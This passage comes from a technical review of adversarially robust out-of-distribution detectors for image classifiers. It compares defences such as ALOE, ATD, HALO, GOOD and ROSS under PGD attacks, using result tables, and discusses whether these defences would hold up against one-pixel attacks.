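The theorem also doesn't show that one-pixel attacks are hard to detect. It applies to the number of changed pixels as well as to L-infinity budgets, but the classifier it implies is robust to only half as much change as the detector. Half of one pixel rounds down to zero, so a detector that catches every one-pixel attack implies only a classifier that works on unaltered images. Similarly, a single parity bit can reveal that one bit of a message is wrong but not which one. The theorem becomes informative at two pixels,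 because a detector robust to any two-pixel change would imply a classifier robust to any one-pixel change.

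## Can detectors be made to withstand them?

Most defences retrain the network on attacked images, often including attacked outliers. Researchers have also trained networks whose confidence on images close to an outlier has a provable upper limit. Another defence, smoothing, leaves the network unchanged and scores several noisy copies of each image.

### Attacked outliers in training

In 2019, Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved that ReLU networks are overconfident far from their training data. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. Multiplying an image's pixel values by larger and larger factors eventually leaves it in a single region, where the gaps between the logits usually keep growing and the top probability approaches 1. Real pixel values can't grow without limit, so the theorem doesn't directly explain why a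 classifier is confident about a house number. But it shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes confidence fall as images become less like the training data.

The same researchers proposed a remedy called ACET. As Bitterwolf and colleagues describe it, ACET trains the classifier normally on in-distribution images and adds a second loss for a separate set of outliers. For each outlier, PGD searches for the change within the budget that makes the classifier most confident, and training then lowers that confidence.

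ATOM trains the network to assign outliers to an extra class instead of giving them low confidence. Training on a huge outlier collection is wasteful if the network already recognises most of it, so ATOM selects outliers that the network can't easily distinguish from in-distribution images. It also attacks some of them to move them closer to the detector's threshold. Like ACET, it doesn't attack in-distribution images during training.

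ALOE, from the team behind ATOM, attacks both groups. For an in-distribution image x with label y and a training outlier o, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\log p_c(o+\delta)\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. PGD finds the change that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and the network learns to resist it. The second term is smallest when all K classes are equally likely. With ten classes, its minimum is 2.30, and it rises to 4.15 if one class has a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. For the second term, PGD looks for the change that makes the probabilities most uneven, and training evens them out again. λ sets how much weight the outliers get.

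OSAD trains without outliers. It uses adversarial training on in-distribution images, adds layers that filter noise out of the features, and trains the network to reconstruct the clean image from the attacked one. These steps are intended to make the features depend more on what the image shows.

### The defences at 8/255

Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained ALOE and OSAD with a budget of 8/255, so their results can't be blamed on a small training budget. They then attacked each detector's own score. The table shows AUROCs on CIFAR-10, with OpenMax as the score for OSAD and HAT:

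| Defence | No attack | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ALOE, softmax | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| OSAD | 0.827 | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| HAT | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

ATOM performs excellently without an attack but very poorly when the in-distribution images are attacked, which its training did not cover. It also does worse than guessing on attacked outliers, even though it was designed to detect them.

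Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) does better than ALOE and OSAD when both groups are attacked, although it is a defence for classifiers and uses no outliers. Adversarial training tends to push the borders between classes further from the training images than necessary, which lowers accuracy. HAT counters this with helper images. If PGD finds the change δ for a training image x, the helper image is x + 2δ, and the network learns to give it the label that an ordinary network gives to x + δ.

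Attacking the training outliers seems to have helped ALOE very little. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also trained a version with unaltered outliers, and its AUROC was almost the same as ALOE's, at 0.527 on attacked outliers and 0.285 with both groups attacked. They argue that outlier training works only when the training outliers resemble those the detector will meet. Their training outliers were photographs of food, which look little like handwritten digits or street scenes.

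### ATD's generated features

ATD, the defence that Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose, tries to get round the shortage of suitable outliers by generating more. A network trained with HAT first turns each image into features. A second network, the discriminator D, decides whether the features come from an in-distribution image. A third, the generator G, turns random numbers z into invented features and tries to fool the discriminator. The discriminator maximises

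$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\log \min_{\delta} D(f(x+\delta)) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\log\big(1-\max_{\delta} D(f(o+\delta))\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)$$

The discriminator D outputs a value close to 1 for features it classifies as in-distribution. The first term trains it on attacked in-distribution images, the second on attacked food photographs and the third on generated features. With α = 0.5, the last two terms have equal weight. ATD doesn't attack the generated features because the generator is already trained to produce features that D misclassifies. It generates features instead of whole images because features have far fewer values, which makes them easier to generate accurately.

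Much of ATD's robustness comes from the HAT network. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary network, the AUROC with both groups attacked fell from 0.693 to 0.029. It fell only to 0.511 when they kept the HAT network but trained the discriminator without attacks. The discriminator can do little if a small change to the image has already distorted the features it receives.

In the same researchers' tests, AutoAttack did little more damage than PGD even with both groups attacked, lowering ATD's AUROC from 0.693 to 0.688.

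RODEO, published in 2024, also addresses the supply of outliers, by using a pretrained image-text model to create training outliers adapted to the in-distribution data. The network can then train on near outliers as well as obviously different images. Neither of the main comparisons includes RODEO, so its figures can't be compared with ATD's.

### HALO's joint objective

Lyons Keenan and colleagues designed HALO to reduce the damage that adversarial training does to performance on unaltered images. ALOE trains only on attacked images. HALO trains on the unaltered image and separately penalises how far an attack can move the network's output. For in-distribution images and outliers, the losses are

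$$\ell_{\text{in}} = -\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\delta} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x+\delta)\big) - \gamma \log p_{\tilde y}(\tilde x)$$

$$\ell_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(o)\,\Vert\,U\big) + \beta \max_{\delta} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(o)\,\Vert\,p(o+\delta)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. U gives every class the same probability. x̃ and ỹ are HAT's helper image and its label. Training minimises the average of the first loss plus η times the average of the second, with β = 3, γ = 0.5 and η = 2.

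The two β terms come from TRADES, an earlier defence for classifiers, and are stricter than a detector needs. If an attack changes an outlier's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the top probability and the entropy stay the same, but the divergence is 1.76. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tried this term because it had worked for classifiers, and found that it also keeps the entropy steady in practice.

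They compared HALO with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using 40 steps of PGD at 8/255. These are the average AUROCs over OpenOOD's six outlier sets:

| Defence | No attack | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 0.967 | 0.095 | 0.646 | 0.005 |
| ALOE | 0.765 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.359 |
| OSAD | 0.791 | 0.572 | 0.622 | 0.396 |
| TRADES | 0.720 | 0.576 | 0.605 | 0.461 |
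| ATD | 0.880 | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.489 |
| HALO | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |

HALO has the best average in every column except the first. ATOM beats it there but has almost no protection for inliers. ATD does much worse here than in its developers' own tests, and its averages would be lower still without the handwritten digits, which it detects almost perfectly under every attack. On the other five outlier sets, ATD averages 0.396 when both inliers and outliers are attacked, below the 0.486 for TRADES, which trains on no outliers at all.

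Extra training data explains part of the gap. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' HAT network was also trained on images labelled by another classifier, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues left out to make the comparison fair. When they gave both methods the extra data, HALO's lead over HAT on attacked outliers shrank to almost nothing (0.801 against 0.798). HALO kept a clearer lead on attacked inliers (0.800 against 0.751), and with both groups attacked, the averages were 0.608 and 0.591. Lyons Keenan and colleagues conclude that HALO retains its advantage, which is true for most outlier sets but overstates the difference in the averages.

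HALO's gains come mainly from training on outliers. In a separate test averaged over three runs, TRADES had an AUROC of 0.576 on attacked inliers. Adding HALO's outlier terms raised this to 0.757, and adding the helper term raised it to 0.776.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that training must include attacks on both inliers and outliers. In their two-dimensional example, which has two classes and two clusters of outliers, a network trained on attacks against just one of these groups resists those attacks but remains vulnerable to attacks on the other group. ATOM behaves much like this on real images, but TRADES doesn't. TRADES trains only on attacked inliers, yet attacking outliers lowers its AUROC by 0.115, compared with 0.144 when inliers are attacked. Its training therefore gives some protection against attacks on outliers, though not enough for a good detector.

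HALO's results under attack barely changed when Lyons Keenan and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps from 40 to 120, and their two black-box attacks did less damage than PGD. But they used AutoAttack only on HALO's class labels, not on its detector. Their PGD also maximised a measure of how uneven the class probabilities are, whereas the detector used GEN, a related entropy score. An attack that matched GEN more closely could lower HALO's results somewhat.

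### The price of robust training

HALO's CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 84.2% of unaltered test images correctly, and 47.6% under AutoAttack. An ordinary network reached 95.2% on unaltered images in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. The networks differ, but a loss of roughly ten points is serious for a system that is rarely attacked. HALO was also worse at detecting unaltered outliers, averaging 0.911 against 0.966 in the same comparison for Outlier Exposure, which trains on outliers without attacking them.

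ImageNet gives a more controlled view of this cost. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 versions of a ResNet-50 that differed only in their training, using 21 post-hoc detectors and eight sets of natural outliers. Some of the networks had been trained on PGD images with different L-infinity budgets:

| Training budget | Classification accuracy | AUROC on natural outliers |
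|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 0.889 |
| 4/255 | 63.9% | 0.803 |
| 8/255 | 54.6% | 0.706 |

At 8/255, the network loses more than 20 points of accuracy, and the detectors become much worse at recognising unaltered outliers. Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training narrows the gaps between logits. The fall in accuracy harms confidence scores such as maximum softmax probability more than nearest-neighbour distance, so a developer who uses a robust classifier may want to switch detectors. The networks were trained without outliers, and the study didn't attack any detectors. The figures therefore show how much robust classification weakens a detector, and a method like HALO could recover part of the loss.

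Among networks more accurate than the standard ResNet-50, detection tended to get slightly worse as accuracy rose.

Robust detectors have also done poorly on harder datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, HALO classified 60.5% of unaltered images correctly and had an average AUROC of 0.772 without an attack. At 8/255, the AUROC fell to 0.520 when either group was attacked and to 0.301 when both were. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that a detector that flags every image would score 0.5. They trained HALO on subsets of CIFAR-100 with 25, 50 and 75 classes to test whether the number of classes caused the drop, but it explained only a small part.

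HALO's results on German traffic signs were far better. With texture photographs as the outliers, its AUROC was 0.998 without an attack and 0.943 when both the signs and the textures were attacked at 8/255. These outliers are easy to detect because traffic signs are standardised and look nothing like close-ups of fabric or bark. The scores are therefore little evidence of how well HALO would detect a sign that belongs to none of the training classes.

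### A limit that holds for every change

Even a long PGD search may miss the worst change. GOOD, a method by Bitterwolf and colleagues, instead calculates an upper limit on the confidence that holds for every change within the budget. It uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each number the network computes with a range.

At the input, a pixel value x becomes the range from x − ε to x + ε. If $\underline{a}_i$ and $\overline{a}_i$ are the lowest and highest possible values of the numbers entering a layer, the highest possible output of a ReLU unit with weights $w_i$ and bias b is

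$$\overline{a}_{\text{new}} = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{w_i>0} w_i\,\overline{a}_i + \sum_{w_i<0} w_i\,\underline{a}_i\Big)$$

The lowest output follows by swapping the two ends of each range. The calculation passes from layer to layer until it gives an upper limit $u_{kl}$ on every difference between two logits, $z_k - z_l$, with $u_{kk}=0$. The confidence limit is then

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max_k\, p_k(x+\delta) \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

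With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, no class can have a probability above 0.23. If the limit is 4, the maximum probability rises to 0.86.

The limit can be higher than anything an attack could achieve, because the method treats each number as if it could vary independently. Suppose an attack can change each of two pixel values, a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, by up to 0.1. One unit computes 2a − b, which ranges from 0.3 to 0.9. Another computes b − a, which ranges from 0 to 0.1 after the ReLU. If a logit difference equals the first unit plus twice the second, its limit is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. But the first unit reaches 0.9 only when a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, which makes the second unit zero, and the true maximum of the logit difference is 0.9.

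In an ordinary network this slack builds up over many layers and makes the limit useless, so GOOD lowers the limit during training with a loss based on a training outlier's largest $u_{kl}$. The outliers used for CIFAR-10 included some images of CIFAR-10 classes, and forcing low confidence on those also lowered it on in-distribution images. A version called GOOD80 therefore applies this loss only to the 80% of outliers with the lowest limits, and trains on the rest without accounting for possible changes to them.

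Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a chimpanzee photograph from CIFAR-100. For every image within 0.01 of it, GOOD80's CIFAR-10 classifier has a confidence below 22.7%, where 10% would mean complete uncertainty. A detector with a threshold of at least 22.7% will therefore flag all of these images, whatever attack produced them. The classifiers also lost little accuracy, which is unusual for certified training. This is probably because the guarantee covers only outliers, so the network's output can still change quickly around in-distribution images.

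The guarantee's main weakness is that it doesn't stop an attacker from making the detector reject a normal image. It also has to be calculated separately for each outlier, and the limit may be much higher for some outliers than for others. The budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for house numbers and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget is about 2.5 brightness levels, less than a third of the 8 levels (8/255) used against ATD and HALO.

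ProoD is a later certified detector based on similar bounds. Azizmalayeri and colleagues wrote in 2022 that certified detectors, including ProoD, could not yet compete with adversarially trained ones against perturbations of up to 8/255. The comparison favours the adversarially trained detectors, though, because their results are uncertified and a stronger attack could still lower them.

### Smoothing an existing detector

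ROSS, which Stoica and colleagues published in May 2026, needs no retraining. It takes any detector score and processes each image as follows:

1. Make 25 copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value, with a standard deviation of 0.1.
2. Compute the original detector score for each copy.
3. Take the median of the 25 scores, m, and their median absolute deviation, s, which is the median distance from m.
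4. Compare m with a threshold t, set so that 95% of held-out in-distribution images have a higher median.

The final score is

$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(t,m) + \max(0,\,m-t)\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{s}\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.05$$

Suppose the threshold t is 0.60. An image with a median of 0.90 and a deviation of 0.01 gets 0.60 + 0.30 × 6 = 2.40. With the same median and a deviation of 0.10, it gets 1.05. An image with a median of 0.50 keeps a score of 0.50 however stable it is. The threshold is needed because some far outliers get very stable but low scores, and a bonus for stability would help them pass.

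The median makes it harder for an attack to succeed by finding one precise combination of pixel values, since most of the noisy copies must also score highly. The deviation is meant to catch outliers whose scores fluctuate. Here are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with and without ROSS:

| Original score | Inliers attacked | With ROSS | Outliers attacked | With ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.279 | 0.523 | 0.038 | 0.527 |
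| Energy | 0.208 | 0.570 | 0.032 | 0.512 |
| fDBD | 0.355 | 0.591 | 0.179 | 0.588 |

On attacked outliers, ROSS raises the AUROC of maximum softmax probability from 0.038 to 0.527, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and FPR95 is still 0.90. ROSS is more useful at a perturbation size of 4/255, where fDBD reaches about 0.74 under either attack. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, all the ROSS results are below 0.5.

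The protection also covers both attacked inliers and attacked outliers, unlike that of some rival methods. PRO, for example, slightly alters each image to lower its score before classifying it as an inlier or outlier. Combined with fDBD, it had an AUROC of 0.541 on attacked inliers at 8/255, but 0.196 on attacked outliers.

More noise gives more protection up to a point, but it also damages detection when there is no attack. These results use GEN as the original score:

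| Noise | No attack | Inliers attacked, 8/255 | Outliers attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.549 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.569 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.558 | 0.505 |

Stoica and colleagues seem too generous when they describe the loss at their chosen setting of 0.1 as minimal. Compared with the lowest noise level, AUROC falls from 0.912 to 0.847 and FPR95 rises from 0.32 to 0.46.

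It's also doubtful that the deviation contributes much. Stoica and colleagues expected in-distribution images to have steadier scores than outliers, and on CIFAR-10 the deviation alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.705. But its AUROC was 0.344 on CIFAR-100 and 0.384 on ImageNet, so outliers tended to have steadier scores there. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the plain median did slightly better than full ROSS for maximum softmax probability and fDBD, and clearly better for energy (0.875 against 0.844). The tests under attack don't include the plain median, so most of the robustness could come from taking the median.

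The main results come from an attack that follows the gradient of the original score and ignores the defence's noise, median and deviation. In their supplement, Stoica and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which targets the whole defence. It used expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over many random versions of the image. The adaptive attack was weaker, leaving AUROC about three points higher than the standard attack did. They explain that at this noise level the original score's gradient guides the attack precisely, while the averaged gradient is noisy.

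This explanation is plausible, but Stoica and colleagues report the adaptive attack only for five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255, not for the 25 copies and 8/255 of the headline result. An attacker who knows the whole defence can always use the standard attack, so the best adaptive attack must be at least as strong. A weaker result means that the adaptive attack they tried was not the best possible one. They also report that black-box attacks with budgets up to 8/255 couldn't reliably lower ROSS's performance, but they give no figures.

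ROSS and HALO can be compared fairly directly, because both teams used ResNet-18 networks, the same six outlier sets and 40 steps of PGD. At 8/255, HALO's AUROC is higher than ROSS's with fDBD by about 0.19 on attacked inliers and 0.21 on attacked outliers. Without an attack, HALO scores 0.911 and ROSS 0.866. ROSS's advantages are practical. It leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged, works on a network that someone else has trained, and took 11.4 milliseconds per image in Stoica and colleagues' test, compared with 9.6 for maximum softmax probability alone.

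### Changes to one or a few pixels

None of the results for these defences involves a one-pixel or few-pixel attack. Azizmalayeri, Lyons Keenan, Stoica and their colleagues all used L-infinity budgets, and GOOD's certificates cover only such budgets. Even the Square Attack on HALO used the same limit of 8/255 for each pixel value.

Robustness to one kind of change needn't carry over to the other. Turning a black pixel white in a CIFAR-10 image is almost exactly as large, in ordinary Euclidean distance, as changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 (1.73 against 1.74). But it changes three of the values by 32 times the L-infinity budget, so a network trained within that budget has never practised on anything like it. Two invented linear scores show how far apart the two kinds of robustness can be:

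| Weights of the score | Largest shift at 8/255 | Largest shift from one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on every value | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1 on the three values of one pixel, 0 elsewhere | 0.09 | 3 |

The second score is ten times as robust as the first under the L-infinity budget, but a hundred times as vulnerable to a one-pixel change. Adversarial training with PGD reduces the total influence of all the pixels, but can still leave a few pixels with strong influence.

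ROSS's noise probably gives little direct protection either. A full change to one pixel is ten times the standard deviation of the noise, so the altered pixel still stands out in all 25 noisy copies, and ROSS takes the median over images that all contain the attack. The noise could still help if the attack also depends on the exact values of the surrounding pixels.

Interval bounds could in principle certify a detector against one-pixel attacks. With a CIFAR-10 image as the outlier, one would let the three values of a single pixel range from 0 to 1, keep the other pixels fixed, calculate an upper bound on the confidence, and repeat this for all 1,024 positions. If every bound were below the threshold, no one-pixel change could make the detector accept that image. The bounds would probably be too loose for an existing network because the altered pixel's values range so widely, so training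 would have to tighten them, as GOOD does for small changes.

A less demanding option is to add few-pixel attacks to the training of a method like HALO or ATD. Sparse adversarial training already uses such attacks to train classifiers, although its apparent success depends heavily on the attack used to test it. A detector trained this way would need testing with sparse PGD and Sparse-RS. It would also need testing with ordinary PGD, in case the added training had weakened its resistance to that attack.
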